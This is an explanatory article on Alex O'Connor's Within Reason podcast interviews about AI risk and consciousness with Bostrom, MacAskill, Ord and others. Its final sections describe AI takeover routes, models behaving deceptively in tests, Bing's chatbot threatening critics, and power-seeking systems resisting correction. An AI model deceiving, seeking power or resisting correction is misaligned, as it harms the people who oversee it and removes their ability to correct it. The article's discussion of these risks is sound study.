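# Alex O'Connor's Within Reason interviews on artificial intelligence, minds and risk

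## The podcast, its host and the episodes that discuss AI

Alex O'Connor, an English broadcaster, hosts *Within Reason*, an interview podcast on philosophy and religion that he began in 2019 and also publishes as video on YouTube. Most of his guests are philosophers, theologians, biblical scholars or scientists. Since September 2024, he has discussed artificial intelligence (AI) with some of them. The early conversations are about whether advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, while the later ones are mostly about whether a machine could have experiences or how AI is affecting music and writing.

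O'Connor was born in 1999 and started posting videos as a teenager under the name CosmicSkeptic. According to *Alex O'Connor*, a short profile by the American science and philosophy television series Closer To Truth, he studied philosophy and theology at St John's College, Oxford, graduated in 2021, and now has two million YouTube subscribers. Apple ranked his *Within Reason* third among philosophy podcasts in Great Britain on 15 June 2026. Closer To Truth also describes him as an agnostic atheist (he does not believe in God, but does not claim to know that there is none) and an emotivist. Emotivists hold that someone who says "cruelty is wrong" is expressing disapproval of cruelty, not stating a fact. O'Connor devoted a July 2025 episode to emotivism, with the philosopher Simon Blackburn.

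O'Connor's view of consciousness is less clear. In the introduction to his May 2025 conversation with the writer Annaka Harris, *Is Consciousness Fundamental?*, he sets out the hypothesis that the universe is fundamentally made of consciousness. He distinguishes this from the claim that the smallest particle is conscious, because on this hypothesis the particle *is* consciousness. He then gives some reasons to take the idea seriously. People generally assume that experience requires something as complex as a brain, but that complexity may be needed only for memory, emotion and a sense of self, which allow creatures to tell each other how they feel. Simpler things might have some rudimentary experience and no way to report it. And if nobody can imagine how consciousness could emerge from matter, perhaps matter emerges from consciousness instead.

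O'Connor puts nearly all of this as a question or behind a "perhaps", and concedes that it "sounds crazy". He is curious about the hypothesis and possibly sympathetic to it, but he does not commit to it. The hypothesis is not quite panpsychism, which the philosopher Philip Goff, who defends it, describes as the view that consciousness pervades the universe and is a fundamental feature of it. If a system can have experiences it cannot report, or report experiences it does not have, then a chatbot's fluent talk about its feelings is weak evidence that it has any, and another system's silence is weak evidence that it has none.

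### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as people, not only particular ones such as playing chess. O'Connor's definition is more demanding. In his written introduction to *We're Not Ready for Artificial General Intelligence*, an episode with the philosopher Will MacAskill, he describes a technology that "can do everything better than us, not just individual tasks". Read literally, that comes close to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. The difference matters when someone gives a date or a probability for "AGI", because a system might match ordinary professionals for some time before it outclassed the best scientists.

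A large language model is an AI system trained first to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. (O'Connor has also questioned ChatGPT in solo videos, but those have no guest and don't count as interviews here.) Because the model acquires its abilities in training, engineers do not write its behaviour line by line. This is one source of the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point outside O'Connor's podcast, in Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). He argues that present systems are "grown not crafted", which makes them unpredictable and hard to control, and he wants an international ban on research toward superintelligence. Emotivists face a further difficulty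 with alignment, because they hold that there are no moral facts for an AI system to follow, only people's attitudes, and people disagree.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term prospects, so it can include disasters that everybody survives. In his introduction to the MacAskill episode, O'Connor imagines a dictatorship that could qualify if it never ended. The dictator doesn't need to threaten anyone with robots, because his AI can use what it has learned about each citizen to genuinely persuade them, controls the information they see and can answer every objection. O'Connor follows his examples with "So warns William MacAskill", which presents them as his guest's worry and doesn't show how likely O'Connor himself thinks such an outcome is.

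Consciousness, meaning subjective experience, is separate from intelligence. A superintelligent machine might feel nothing and still be dangerous, and a mouse can presumably suffer without being clever. A guest can therefore worry a lot about what AI will do but little about what it feels, or the reverse.

### The episodes

At least nine episodes discuss AI. Five are mainly about it, and the other four each have one chapter on it.

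| Episode | Date | Guest | Question about AI | Time on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #81 | 1 September 2024 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | How can people prevent an AI catastrophe? | Main subject |
| #129 | November 2025 | Will MacAskill, philosopher | Is the world ready for AGI? | Main subject |
| #131 | November 2025 | Toby Ord, philosopher | Will AI destroy humanity? | Main subject |
| #144 | 25 February 2026 | Sam Harris, neuroscientist and writer | Is AI lying to us about consciousness? | About 5 of 112 minutes |
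| #149 | 2 April 2026 | Philip Pullman, novelist | What do people in the creative industries fear from AI? | Last 7 of 87 minutes |
| #152 | April 2026 | Anil Seth, neuroscientist | Can AI be conscious? | Main subject |
| #154 | 4 May 2026 | Jonny Thomson, philosopher | Could AI be Epicurean? | About 8 of 108 minutes |
| #155 | 13 May 2026 | Adam Neely, musician | Is AI music really music? | Main subject |
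| #158 | 18 June 2026 | Keith Frankish, philosopher | Can AI be conscious? | Last 8 of 127 minutes |

The four single chapters total a little under half an hour, out of more than seven hours of talk. They are asides, and a guest with five minutes at the end of a long interview does not have time to answer objections properly.

AI came late to the podcast. O'Connor's *Explore every episode of the podcast Within Reason* lists episodes 5 to 25, which ran from June 2019 to April 2023, with their guests. The descriptions cover topics such as God, veganism, free speech and meritocracy, and none mentions AI. Bostrom's episode of *Within Reason* appeared a year and a half after episode 25. After another long gap, O'Connor released two AI episodes in November 2025 and six between February and June 2026. By 2026 the subject had shifted away from catastrophe. All three episodes on catastrophe date from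 2024 and 2025, and none of the 2026 AI chapter titles mentions extinction or a takeover.

The run of AI episodes seems to stop in June. O'Connor lists no chapter on AI in any episode from #160, in July, to #167, in mid-October, although two of them are about consciousness: the broadcaster Robert Lawrence Kuhn's survey of every theory of it, and the journalist Michael Pollan's case for taking plants seriously. The table therefore omits both, along with the earlier conversations about consciousness with Annaka Harris, the theologian David Bentley Hart and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Metzinger's omission is surprising, since O'Connor's *Within Reason* notes list AI among Metzinger's research interests, but their two-hour conversation is about meditation and reports of "pure" consciousness. The episode with the physicist David Deutsch (#102, April 2025) comes closer to the subject. He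 and O'Connor discussed whether people today are more intelligent than their distant ancestors, and what part the creation of explanations plays in intelligence, but the episode summary does not mention machines.

Selecting episodes by their chapter lists can miss brief discussions of AI. O'Connor and a guest may well have spent two minutes on ChatGPT in a chapter on something else.

Unlike the other chapters on AI, the Thomson chapter approaches the subject through ancient ethics. Thomson came on to discuss Epicurus, the Greek philosopher who held that the aim of life is pleasure, which he understood largely as freedom from pain and anxiety. O'Connor's *Within Reason* chapter list places "Could AI be Epicurean?" between a chapter on immoral pleasures and one on the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that would give its user any pleasant experience on demand. This placement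 suggests a reason for asking the question. If pleasure is what makes a life go well, nothing can go well or badly for a machine that feels no pleasure, so the ethical question depends on whether AI can be conscious.

### AI and creative work

Neely, a jazz bassist in New York who makes video essays about music, had already published a long video about Suno, a service that turns a written prompt into a finished song. New Savanna's *Adam Neely* (2026) reproduces the video's outline, which runs from deskilling and narcissism through good uses of Suno to techno-optimism. O'Connor links to the video and covers much of the same ground in his chapters, but he pushes back in some of his questions, asking whether AI is just the new sampling (the reuse of pieces of old recordings) and whether such tools are inevitable. In the video, Neely draws on an informal survey of his followers. He reports that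 nobody answered his first question with anything musical. They wrote about saving time, saving money and replacing friends, so Suno lets them make the same music "faster, cheaper, and lonelier". Followers of a musician who choose to answer a survey don't represent Suno's users, so the finding is better read as an illustration of his argument than as evidence for it. Neely does not reject all AI. In an April 2026 interview summarised in Nickels's *Adam Neely on the Hidden Cost of AI Music*, he says he uses software that separates a recording into its individual parts, and he objects to grouping such tools with Suno and its rival Udio.

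Outside the podcast, Pullman's complaint has been about payment. He told the BBC that AI companies could do what they liked with his work if they paid him, and that taking it without paying was "immoral but unfortunately not illegal" (*Author Philip Pullman calls on government to act over 'wicked' AI scraping*). A licensing law would address much of this complaint. It would do much less for Neely, who is cautiously hopeful about schemes that credit the musicians behind an AI system's output but worries mainly about what happens to music when people stop making it and hearing it together.

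### The record

The sources for what was said are the recordings, O'Connor's show notes and machine-made transcripts. The show notes usually contain a line or two about the guest and a list of timestamped chapter titles, which show that a question came up and roughly how long it was discussed, but not how the guest answered it. The transcripts don't identify the speakers, so a reader can mistake O'Connor's words for the guest's. This matters because a good interviewer will often state an objection as strongly as possible without believing it. On his website, O'Connor limits the full recordings of some episodes, including MacAskill's, to paying subscribers, but anyone can read his written introductions.

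O'Connor's listing has two episodes numbered #149, the Pullman conversation and one on Blaise Pascal from the week before, and no #148, so the date identifies the Pullman conversation better than the number does. The Harris interview seems to have two dates. O'Connor released it in February 2026, and *What Is Experience?* (Harris, 2026), dated 23 June, appears to present the same conversation, with "AI and deception" among its topics.

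Titles are the least reliable part of the record because they are written to attract viewers. The Pullman interview is called "My Problem With C.S. Lewis" in the podcast feed but has a much milder title on O'Connor's website. Neely's is called "AI Music is Not Music", which is blunter than one might expect from someone who uses AI tools himself. In January 2026 O'Connor was a guest on another show for three and a half hours, and the full title of Bach and Arthur Podcast's *Alex O'Connor on New Atheism's Failures, Consequentialism's Flaws* (2026) also includes "Why Everything is Conscious". Someone who knew only the title would take him for a panpsychist, but he doesn't go that far in his own written account of the idea. The clearest example is episode 17, "Why I'm a Christian Now", released on April Fools' Day, in which O'Connor spends almost an hour and a half defending his supposed conversion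 to Christianity against a fellow YouTuber's criticisms.

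## 2024 and 2025: Nick Bostrom and Will MacAskill on preparing for powerful AI

O'Connor's first guest on AI was Nick Bostrom, whose bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to start the public argument about whether AI could end in disaster. Bostrom had since also asked what people would do with themselves if AI went well. The interview, *How To Prevent AI Catastrophe* (O'Connor, 2024), covers both questions in about an hour.

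Bostrom thinks people must solve three problems before they can expect a good outcome. Recall's *Are We Headed For AI Utopia Or Disaster?*, a machine summary of an interview he gave that June, lists them as alignment, governance and the ethics of digital minds. Governance here means making sure that whoever controls powerful AI doesn't use it for war or oppression. The ethics of digital minds concerns how people ought to treat AI systems if those systems are sentient, meaning that they can feel pleasure or pain. The AI-generated abstract of O'Connor's interview instead gives AI surpassing human abilities as the third challenge and mentions sentience separately. The June version makes more sense, because AI surpassing people is the reason the other problems are urgent.

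Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved or make them worse. An AI system that does exactly what a tyrant intends is perfectly aligned with the tyrant. If the system can also suffer, people may not realize it because the system obeys.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people have built superintelligence safely, govern it sensibly and make good use of the enormous wealth it brings. Human labour is then obsolete, and people live in what he calls "post-instrumentality", a condition in which nothing useful depends on anyone's effort. He compares humanity to a greyhound that catches the mechanical lure and has never thought about what to do with it.

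Losing paid work is the less serious part of the problem, since plenty of retired people live happily without jobs. But they still exercise to stay fit and look after their grandchildren because somebody has to. If a pill kept them just as fit and a robot cared for the children better, they would lose those reasons too. Part of Bostrom's answer is that people can adopt goals they can only meet through their own effort. In golf, for example, having a machine drop the ball into the hole wouldn't count as playing. It is less clear whether such goals would satisfy someone who wants to be needed as well as busy.

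O'Connor's side of the conversation is harder to report because the abstract covers Bostrom's themes but none of O'Connor's questions. O'Connor wrote only two sentences to accompany the episode, one on what Bostrom is known for and one on the subject of *Deep Utopia*, so any doubts he raised are only in the recording.

### Superpersuasion, drones and Gutenberg

Fourteen months later, O'Connor interviewed Will MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. MacAskill works at Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligence. The interview's public chapter titles follow the case he had been making all year, including in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. He discussed the paper on Forethought's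 podcast and at greater length with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good.

O'Connor begins his written introduction by steering readers away from the image of silver robots fighting for control of the world. His main example is "superpersuasion", the persuasive power of an AI system that knows how someone thinks better than that person does. He imagines a dictator using it to win over his citizens by argument, and a scammer or a foreign army using the same tool.

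Researchers have since tested parts of this idea. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI, and then rate it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted people's ratings on average, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI shifted them.

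| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

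This confirms that AI can beat the best human persuaders in text, but its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster, rather than from the intimate knowledge of the listener that O'Connor describes. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.6 either way). About half of the initial opponents still didn't support the proposal afterwards, so "superpersuasion" is a strong word for this result.

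Some models are more persuasive than others, and a government that ran the nation's chatbots could choose among them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two survey experiments with a combined sample of 19,145. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. O'Connor's dictator also censors his opponents and fakes the news. Both are old techniques that work without a superhuman debater, and neither study measures how much they would add to the chatbots' influence.

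O'Connor's other example is an army of mosquito-sized autonomous drones carrying bioweapons that AI has helped to develop. He asks the reader to imagine being in charge of national security and having to stop them. An attacker needs only a few drones to get through, so the defender has to stop nearly all of them. He puts no probability on this and doesn't say how near the technology is, so the example only illustrates how AI could favour attack over defence. He raised the drones again in his next conversation about AI.

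He then compares the present to 1440, when Johannes Gutenberg could not have foreseen Amazon's Black Friday sale on Kindle ebooks, and asks the reader to imagine a change "100x more radical and 1000x faster". Taken literally, that speed would fit the nearly six centuries since 1440 into about seven months. MacAskill's own figures are lower. He told 80,000 Hours that AI might bring a century of technological progress in a decade, and perhaps as much as a thousand years' worth, which is 10 to 100 times the normal pace. If people today can foresee as little as Gutenberg could, the drones on O'Connor's list of dangers may be the wrong thing to prepare for, and it would be better to improve how quickly governments can respond to surprises.

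### Why alignment is not enough

In MacAskill's account to 80,000 Hours, AI systems become good enough to do AI research themselves, which speeds up the development of better AI. This feedback is the "intelligence explosion". The resulting systems then speed up research in other fields, but human decision-making does not get faster.

He illustrates the mismatch by imagining that the century from 1925 to 2025 had taken ten years. The bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later said that he and the others would probably have taken much riskier actions if they'd had 24 hours to decide instead of 13 days. Even if every AI system were perfectly aligned, the people giving the orders would still have too little time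 to think.

MacAskill agrees that people can leave many problems for aligned superintelligence to solve, but says some decisions will come before governments are ready to rely on AI advice. Governments can't hand work to AI as quickly as companies can, because they have to deal with procurement rules, data privacy and the question of whether a machine has any right to make political decisions. He also concedes that progress would be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while new drugs were held up by human trials, and a proper study of how diet in early life affects lifespan might still take 70 years.

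O'Connor's chapters then turn to coups. Anyone trying to seize a government has always needed many people to cooperate, because soldiers have to carry out orders and officials have to keep the state running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection, because a leader with loyal AI soldiers and administrators would need very few human accomplices. Better alignment makes this danger worse if it means only that the AI does what its controller wants.

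Tom Davidson, MacAskill's colleague at Forethought, told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that his recent work concerns this danger rather than the more familiar one of AI systems rising up by themselves. His proposed safeguards include checking AI systems for secret loyalties, dividing control of military AI among several people, and building systems that put the law above any individual's orders. The last is hard because both sides in a constitutional crisis usually say the law supports them. MacAskill was still working on this in 2026, when he told 80,000 Hours that constitutional crises and a group's attempts to seize power are among the rare cases where an AI's behavior matters most.

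MacAskill says in the 2025 80,000 Hours interview that there is no wider panic because most people don't know what is coming, and that governments would behave very differently if they saw even a significant chance of an intelligence explosion soon. He was once a sceptic himself, and argued in an earlier article that any given generation is unlikely to live at the most important moment in history and that technological progress had been steady for a century. He changed his mind partly because of the early weeks of Covid, when people who took exponential growth seriously predicted events better than people who assumed life would go on as usual.

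But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. MacAskill admitted in the same interview that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, did not share many of his views. They tend to rely on long-run trends, as he used to. Someone who agreed with them in 2025 could have understood his argument and still not panicked.

### China, lock-in and effective altruism

MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours that he recommends slowing the intelligence explosion. He thinks it would be good for an economy to grow by about 10% a year, as China's did at its fastest, but he worries about rates of 50% or 100%, which he thinks are possible given the arguments for an explosion.

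The obvious objection is that China won't slow down, and O'Connor spends longer on it than on the general question of what to do. If American companies hold back, Chinese ones may reach superintelligence first, which would leave the world with the same risks and give an authoritarian government the advantage. The objection assumes that China would race ahead whatever the United States did, and that neither country could check whether the other was keeping to an agreement. It is a strong argument against stopping alone but a much weaker one against Davidson's safeguards, since a country can divide control of its military AI without slowing its research.

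MacAskill has since proposed that a coalition of democracies build superintelligence together as a safer way to compete, according to 80,000 Hours host Wiblin's summary of their 2026 interview. The proposal accepts much of the objection about China, because the coalition would still be trying to get there first. But its members would not have to race each other, and could use some of their lead to proceed more cautiously. China might, however, see the coalition as an attempt at domination and speed up.

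The longest chapter of the O'Connor episode, at 14 minutes, covers value lock-in, which happens when one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time with no practical way to revise it. MacAskill had set out the idea in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). No ideology has ruled forever, because rulers die, their successors disagree and rival states conquer them. AI could weaken each of these causes of change. A ruler could hand power to a system that never dies and whose goals can be copied exactly, and use it to suppress dissent. If his state controlled the whole world, there would be no rival state to conquer it.

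People could lock in bad values without malicious intent. If the most respected people of 1700 had been able to fix their values permanently, many of them would have preserved slavery. In the Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)*, an interview from the same month with a confusingly similar title, MacAskill discusses the risk of moral error and argues that improving the quality of the future deserves as much attention as preventing catastrophe. As an emotivist, O'Connor can't quite put the point that way, because he thinks there are no moral facts for a society to get wrong, but he can still disapprove of a world in which nobody is able to change their mind.

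It is hard to guard against lock-in without locking something in, because any constitution strong enough to keep the future open has to fix some rules, and the people who write it may choose badly. Doing nothing is no safer if someone else is ready to choose. MacAskill doesn't claim to know what people should aim for. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies are trying to build a world that humans would share with trillions of AI beings, and said, "I have no clue what that good society looks like." This is close to Bostrom's greyhound analogy, except that MacAskill wants people to think about the goal before they reach it.

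O'Connor ends by asking whether effective altruists should focus on AGI. MacAskill has moved his research there. He explained the choice to 80,000 Hours partly by recalling the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, which he attended and found frustratingly speculative. The ideas became enormously influential, and he hopes that early work on other neglected problems could also become influential. But that is one success, and speculative research that led nowhere is easy to forget. Effective altruists who give to malaria charities can estimate how many lives they save, but nobody can estimate that for a paper about coups.

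### Tracking microchips

O'Connor was not satisfied with MacAskill's answer about solutions. Later that November, in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he told his next guest on the subject, the philosopher Toby Ord, that he had asked MacAskill what people could do. He remembered the answer as "a little bit like" a shrug, followed by a suggestion that they might persuade the government to "track microchips or something". He said the path had been unclear and that this might have left some listeners scared. He had also asked MacAskill what he would do first as dictator for an hour, which gave MacAskill a chance to name a single policy.

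O'Connor was paraphrasing from memory and for comic effect, and the idea is better than he made it sound. Training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which are hard to hide once they fill a data centre. A government that knows where the chips are has some chance of noticing a secret project. Tracking could help with the objection about China, because two rivals are more likely to agree to slow down if each can check on the other. But tracking can't produce the agreement, and somebody would still have to decide what the chips may be used for.

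Besides slowing the explosion, MacAskill proposes helping people to start relying on AI advice quickly, above all in government. He told 80,000 Hours that this is among the most important ideas to come out of his research. By 2026, according to Wiblin, he regarded the character of AI models as the most underrated way to improve the future, and he warned against locking in today's best guesses about what is good. These proposals are more substantial than O'Connor's joke suggests, but almost all are jobs for governments, AI companies or researchers, so an ordinary listener wondering what to do next would have had some reason to share his complaint.

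## November 2025: Toby Ord on whether AI will destroy humanity

Toby Ord is an Australian philosopher who studies AI governance at Oxford University. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from several causes. He gave unaligned AI 1 in 10, pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. He reviewed these risks in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but gave no new numbers. He thought that governments had begun to take AI risk seriously, but that competition between the largest technology companies had increased the risk.

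O'Connor opened *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* by reading Ord a line from the book, which calls AI "the most speculative case for a major risk", and asked whether that was still true. Ord said the case was less speculative now. In 2020 many people wouldn't consider it at all, but the heads of leading AI companies had since signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. He added that some bright people in the field still think the danger is overblown, and that their view deserves respect. In the book, Ord gave his highest estimate, 1 in 10, to the risk he considered most speculative. That can be reasonable, since a lack of evidence about machines nobody has built doesn't show that they will be safe, but the estimate is Ord's judgement and nobody could calculate it from data.

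O'Connor had found little reassurance in his talk with MacAskill, and he asked why Ord didn't think disaster was almost inevitable. Ord replied that AI systems might lack some ingredient of intelligence, such as real agency or creativity, and that the breakthroughs needed to supply it might never come. Ord also said alignment might be easier than people fear. But he thought it just as plausible that building AI would be the worst thing humanity has ever done.

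### Why AI might level off near human ability

O'Connor then raised an idea from Ord's writing, that AI might level off at around the human level because of the way language models learn. O'Connor was surprised he had never thought of this himself. Like many others, he had expected AI to surpass people at everything as completely as chess programs had at chess.

The leading systems of the 2010s learned games such as Go by reinforcement learning, often by playing against copies of themselves. Because they weren't imitating people, they passed the human level without slowing down. But they learned slowly, because the only information they got from a whole game of Go was whether their strategy won. They were also narrow. Ord told 80,000 Hours in an earlier interview that DeepMind's AlphaZero could play chess, shogi and Go but no game that involved chance or hidden cards.

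A language model guesses each next word, and training then adjusts it to make the word the writer actually used more likely. This feedback on every word provides far more information for the same amount of computing, which is why the models improved so fast. But a perfect score at this task means writing what a person would have written, so the training moves the model up to the human range and no further. In his 2024 talk, Ord contrasted this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who expected AI to pass quickly through the narrow range of human abilities because there is nothing special about it. Ord answered that this range is special for a system that learns from human text.

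Ord allowed some exceptions. For example, a good model can immediately explain a topic in 26 words, the first beginning with A and the last with Z. He doubts Oscar Wilde could have done this at a dinner party.

The argument also has a gap, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A scientist writes down the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a model that could reliably predict that result from the first half of the paper would have to understand the experiment better than the scientist did beforehand. Perfect prediction could therefore take a model well past the human level, although real training may never get close to that.

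By the time of the interview, developers were combining the two methods. They trained a model on about 10 trillion words of human text and then applied reinforcement learning to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Ord said this was already pushing models past the human barrier on some of those tasks, so the plateau he described applies mainly to work that is hard to check. He also expected the new method to become expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's published results to compare giving a model more reinforcement learning with letting it do more computing each time it answers a question. An improvement that took 100 times as much computing when answering typically took 10,000 times as much in training.

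O'Connor said the plateau "feels good" but did little to ease his fear of killer drones. He was right to separate the two. A drone doesn't have to be cleverer than a person to find and kill people, so a limit on AI's intelligence would not make such weapons safe.

### The argument a year later

Ord returned to the subject in July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. By then he could see how AI systems would become superhuman at skills with checkable answers, but not how they would at almost anything else. For example, it eventually becomes clear whether a café makes money, but a system learning to run one by trial and error might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Developers can instead have another model grade the work. Ord worried that this mostly teaches a system to avoid mistakes the grader can spot, so its answers may become vaguer and harder to fault without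 becoming more accurate.

Mathematics was the best test of the first group. An OpenAI model had recently disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought a square grid was about the best arrangement. Ord was impressed, particularly because the disproof connected two previously unlinked areas of mathematics. But he thought mathematicians who feared for their jobs were forgetting how much of their work comes before the proof. Ord calculated that if a machine could settle any mathematical statement in a microsecond and simply went through all possible statements, the stars would burn out before it reached the unit distance conjecture, so somebody still has to decide which questions are interesting. He saw no sign that AI could do this or invent a new field, as Claude Shannon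 did with information theory. Wiblin expected it to do both soon, and Ord agreed that it might.

AI has since solved much harder problems. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an open question in the theory of computation since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson wrote about them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The best mathematicians had failed to solve either problem, so AI's ability to prove theorems clearly doesn't plateau at the human level. But people had chosen both questions decades earlier, so these results don't test Ord's point about finding new ones.

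Outside mathematics, the best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. It rates a model by the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this figure is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar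 acceleration from 2024 but warned that it might not extend to work that is hard to verify.

This is the pattern Ord described, but it looks more like a lag than a plateau, because Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving at the hard-to-score tasks.

Later evidence counts more against his forecast. Wiblin's summary of the July interview gives 2038 as Ord's median date for transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. He chose a late date partly because he doubts that AI can do the creative part of AI research, and said that even instantaneous programming might not bring the date forward much. Four months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified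 tasks about twice as fast as they had been up to October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. That makes a long wait less likely, but it doesn't refute Ord, who had allowed for a temporary speed-up and put a 20% chance on transformative AI within five years. Outsiders also can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

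### Four routes to catastrophe

When O'Connor brought up the drones, Ord answered that an AI takeover is only one of about four ways things could go badly wrong. In a takeover, a system has goals that conflict with people's goals, and it acts to disempower people so that they can't stop it. His estimate of 1 in 10 refers to this danger.

People could also use AI to take over. A president might command an army of drones loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company might ask a superintelligent system how to seize power, and rule through a puppet politician from the opposition party. Ord thinks this could end in a world dictatorship, which Hitler and Stalin might have achieved if they had got the most advanced technology of their time before their rivals. He pointed out that any AI capable of taking over by itself could also do it at someone's request.

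AI could also help someone make a weapon that kills everyone, most obviously an engineered virus. The system only has to answer scientific questions truthfully for a terrorist who has an undergraduate's knowledge of biology and needs a professor's. It doesn't need any goals of its own. In Ord's 2024 account, AI speeds up an existing trend in which each new technique in biology soon becomes available to people with less skill and simpler laboratories. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, but the more people who are able to, the more likely it is that one of them does.

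The last route is gradual disempowerment. Ord imagines AI systems that earn their own income and do people's jobs better than people can. Everyone might get richer, but the AI systems would get richer faster. Suppose they began with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 30% a year while people's grew by 3%. After 20 years, people would be 80% richer, and the AI systems would own just over half of everything. Ord expects the systems to gain power as they gain wealth, until people are at their mercy. His version depends on AI being able to keep what it earns. If companies own the systems, the money goes to shareholders instead, and the danger is closer to a takeover by a few rich people.

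Ord didn't know which route was the most dangerous, and he warned that some attempts to block one make others worse. He gave no example, but keeping the most powerful models inside a few closely guarded companies would be one. It would make the models harder for terrorists to use, but would also give the people who run those companies more power.

O'Connor's drones could belong to the second route or, if they carry bioweapons, to the third. Ord never said how likely he thought they were.

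### What it means for an AI to "want" something

Ord also told O'Connor that some recent models had behaved deceptively when researchers tested them. O'Connor said this sounded terrifying, but he could see why talk of an AI's goals might strike listeners as science fiction. They would picture a conscious Terminator that wants power because power feels good. He asked Ord what "want" means here, if not that.

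Ord gave the example of a chess program that learns by reinforcement. The program starts with random moves. When it happens to win, training makes moves like the winning ones more likely, and over many games it learns to threaten the king, protect its pieces and disguise its attacks. Researchers call the feedback "reward", by analogy with pleasure, but it is only a number that determines how the program changes. Ord said that such systems needn't have any experiences and probably don't at present. Saying that the program wants to win means that it reliably picks moves that lead to winning.

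A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't have goals even in this sense. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened several people who had criticised it, and O'Connor read some of its threats aloud. Ord was disgusted that Microsoft had released it. In his 2024 talk he had said that the system wasn't really trying to get revenge but was simulating a character who would. He told O'Connor that the newer training in programming and mathematics makes models more like the chess program, and that he finds this "quite sad".

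Goals of this kind are enough to cause trouble. Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver pizza. If it falls into a hole, breaks down or gets arrested, the pizza won't arrive, so it has a reason to avoid these even without a fear of death. Money would let it buy what it needs or pay for help, and influence would let it call in favours. The same is true of almost any other goal, so Ord expects capable systems with very different goals to seek money and power.

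O'Connor compared this to saying that a fire "wants" to spread to the next piece of wood, which nobody would take to mean that the fire is conscious. He then concluded, reassuringly, that if a system has whatever basic goal people gave it, it can't replace that goal with another, so the only remaining worry is that it might pursue the right goal in the wrong way.

The comparison with fire works for consciousness but not for danger. A fire stops at a wide river because it can't look for another way across. The chess program does look for another way when its opponent blocks an attack, and the robot's reasons for seeking money depend on the same ability.

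Ord largely accepted O'Connor's conclusion. He didn't see how a system could replace its most basic goal, but he couldn't rule it out because nobody understands the inner workings of these networks well. One good reason to agree with them is that a system that chooses by its present goal would normally keep it, since a later version with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. This is reassuring only if the goal is right, because a system with the wrong goal would have the same reason to resist people who try to correct it.

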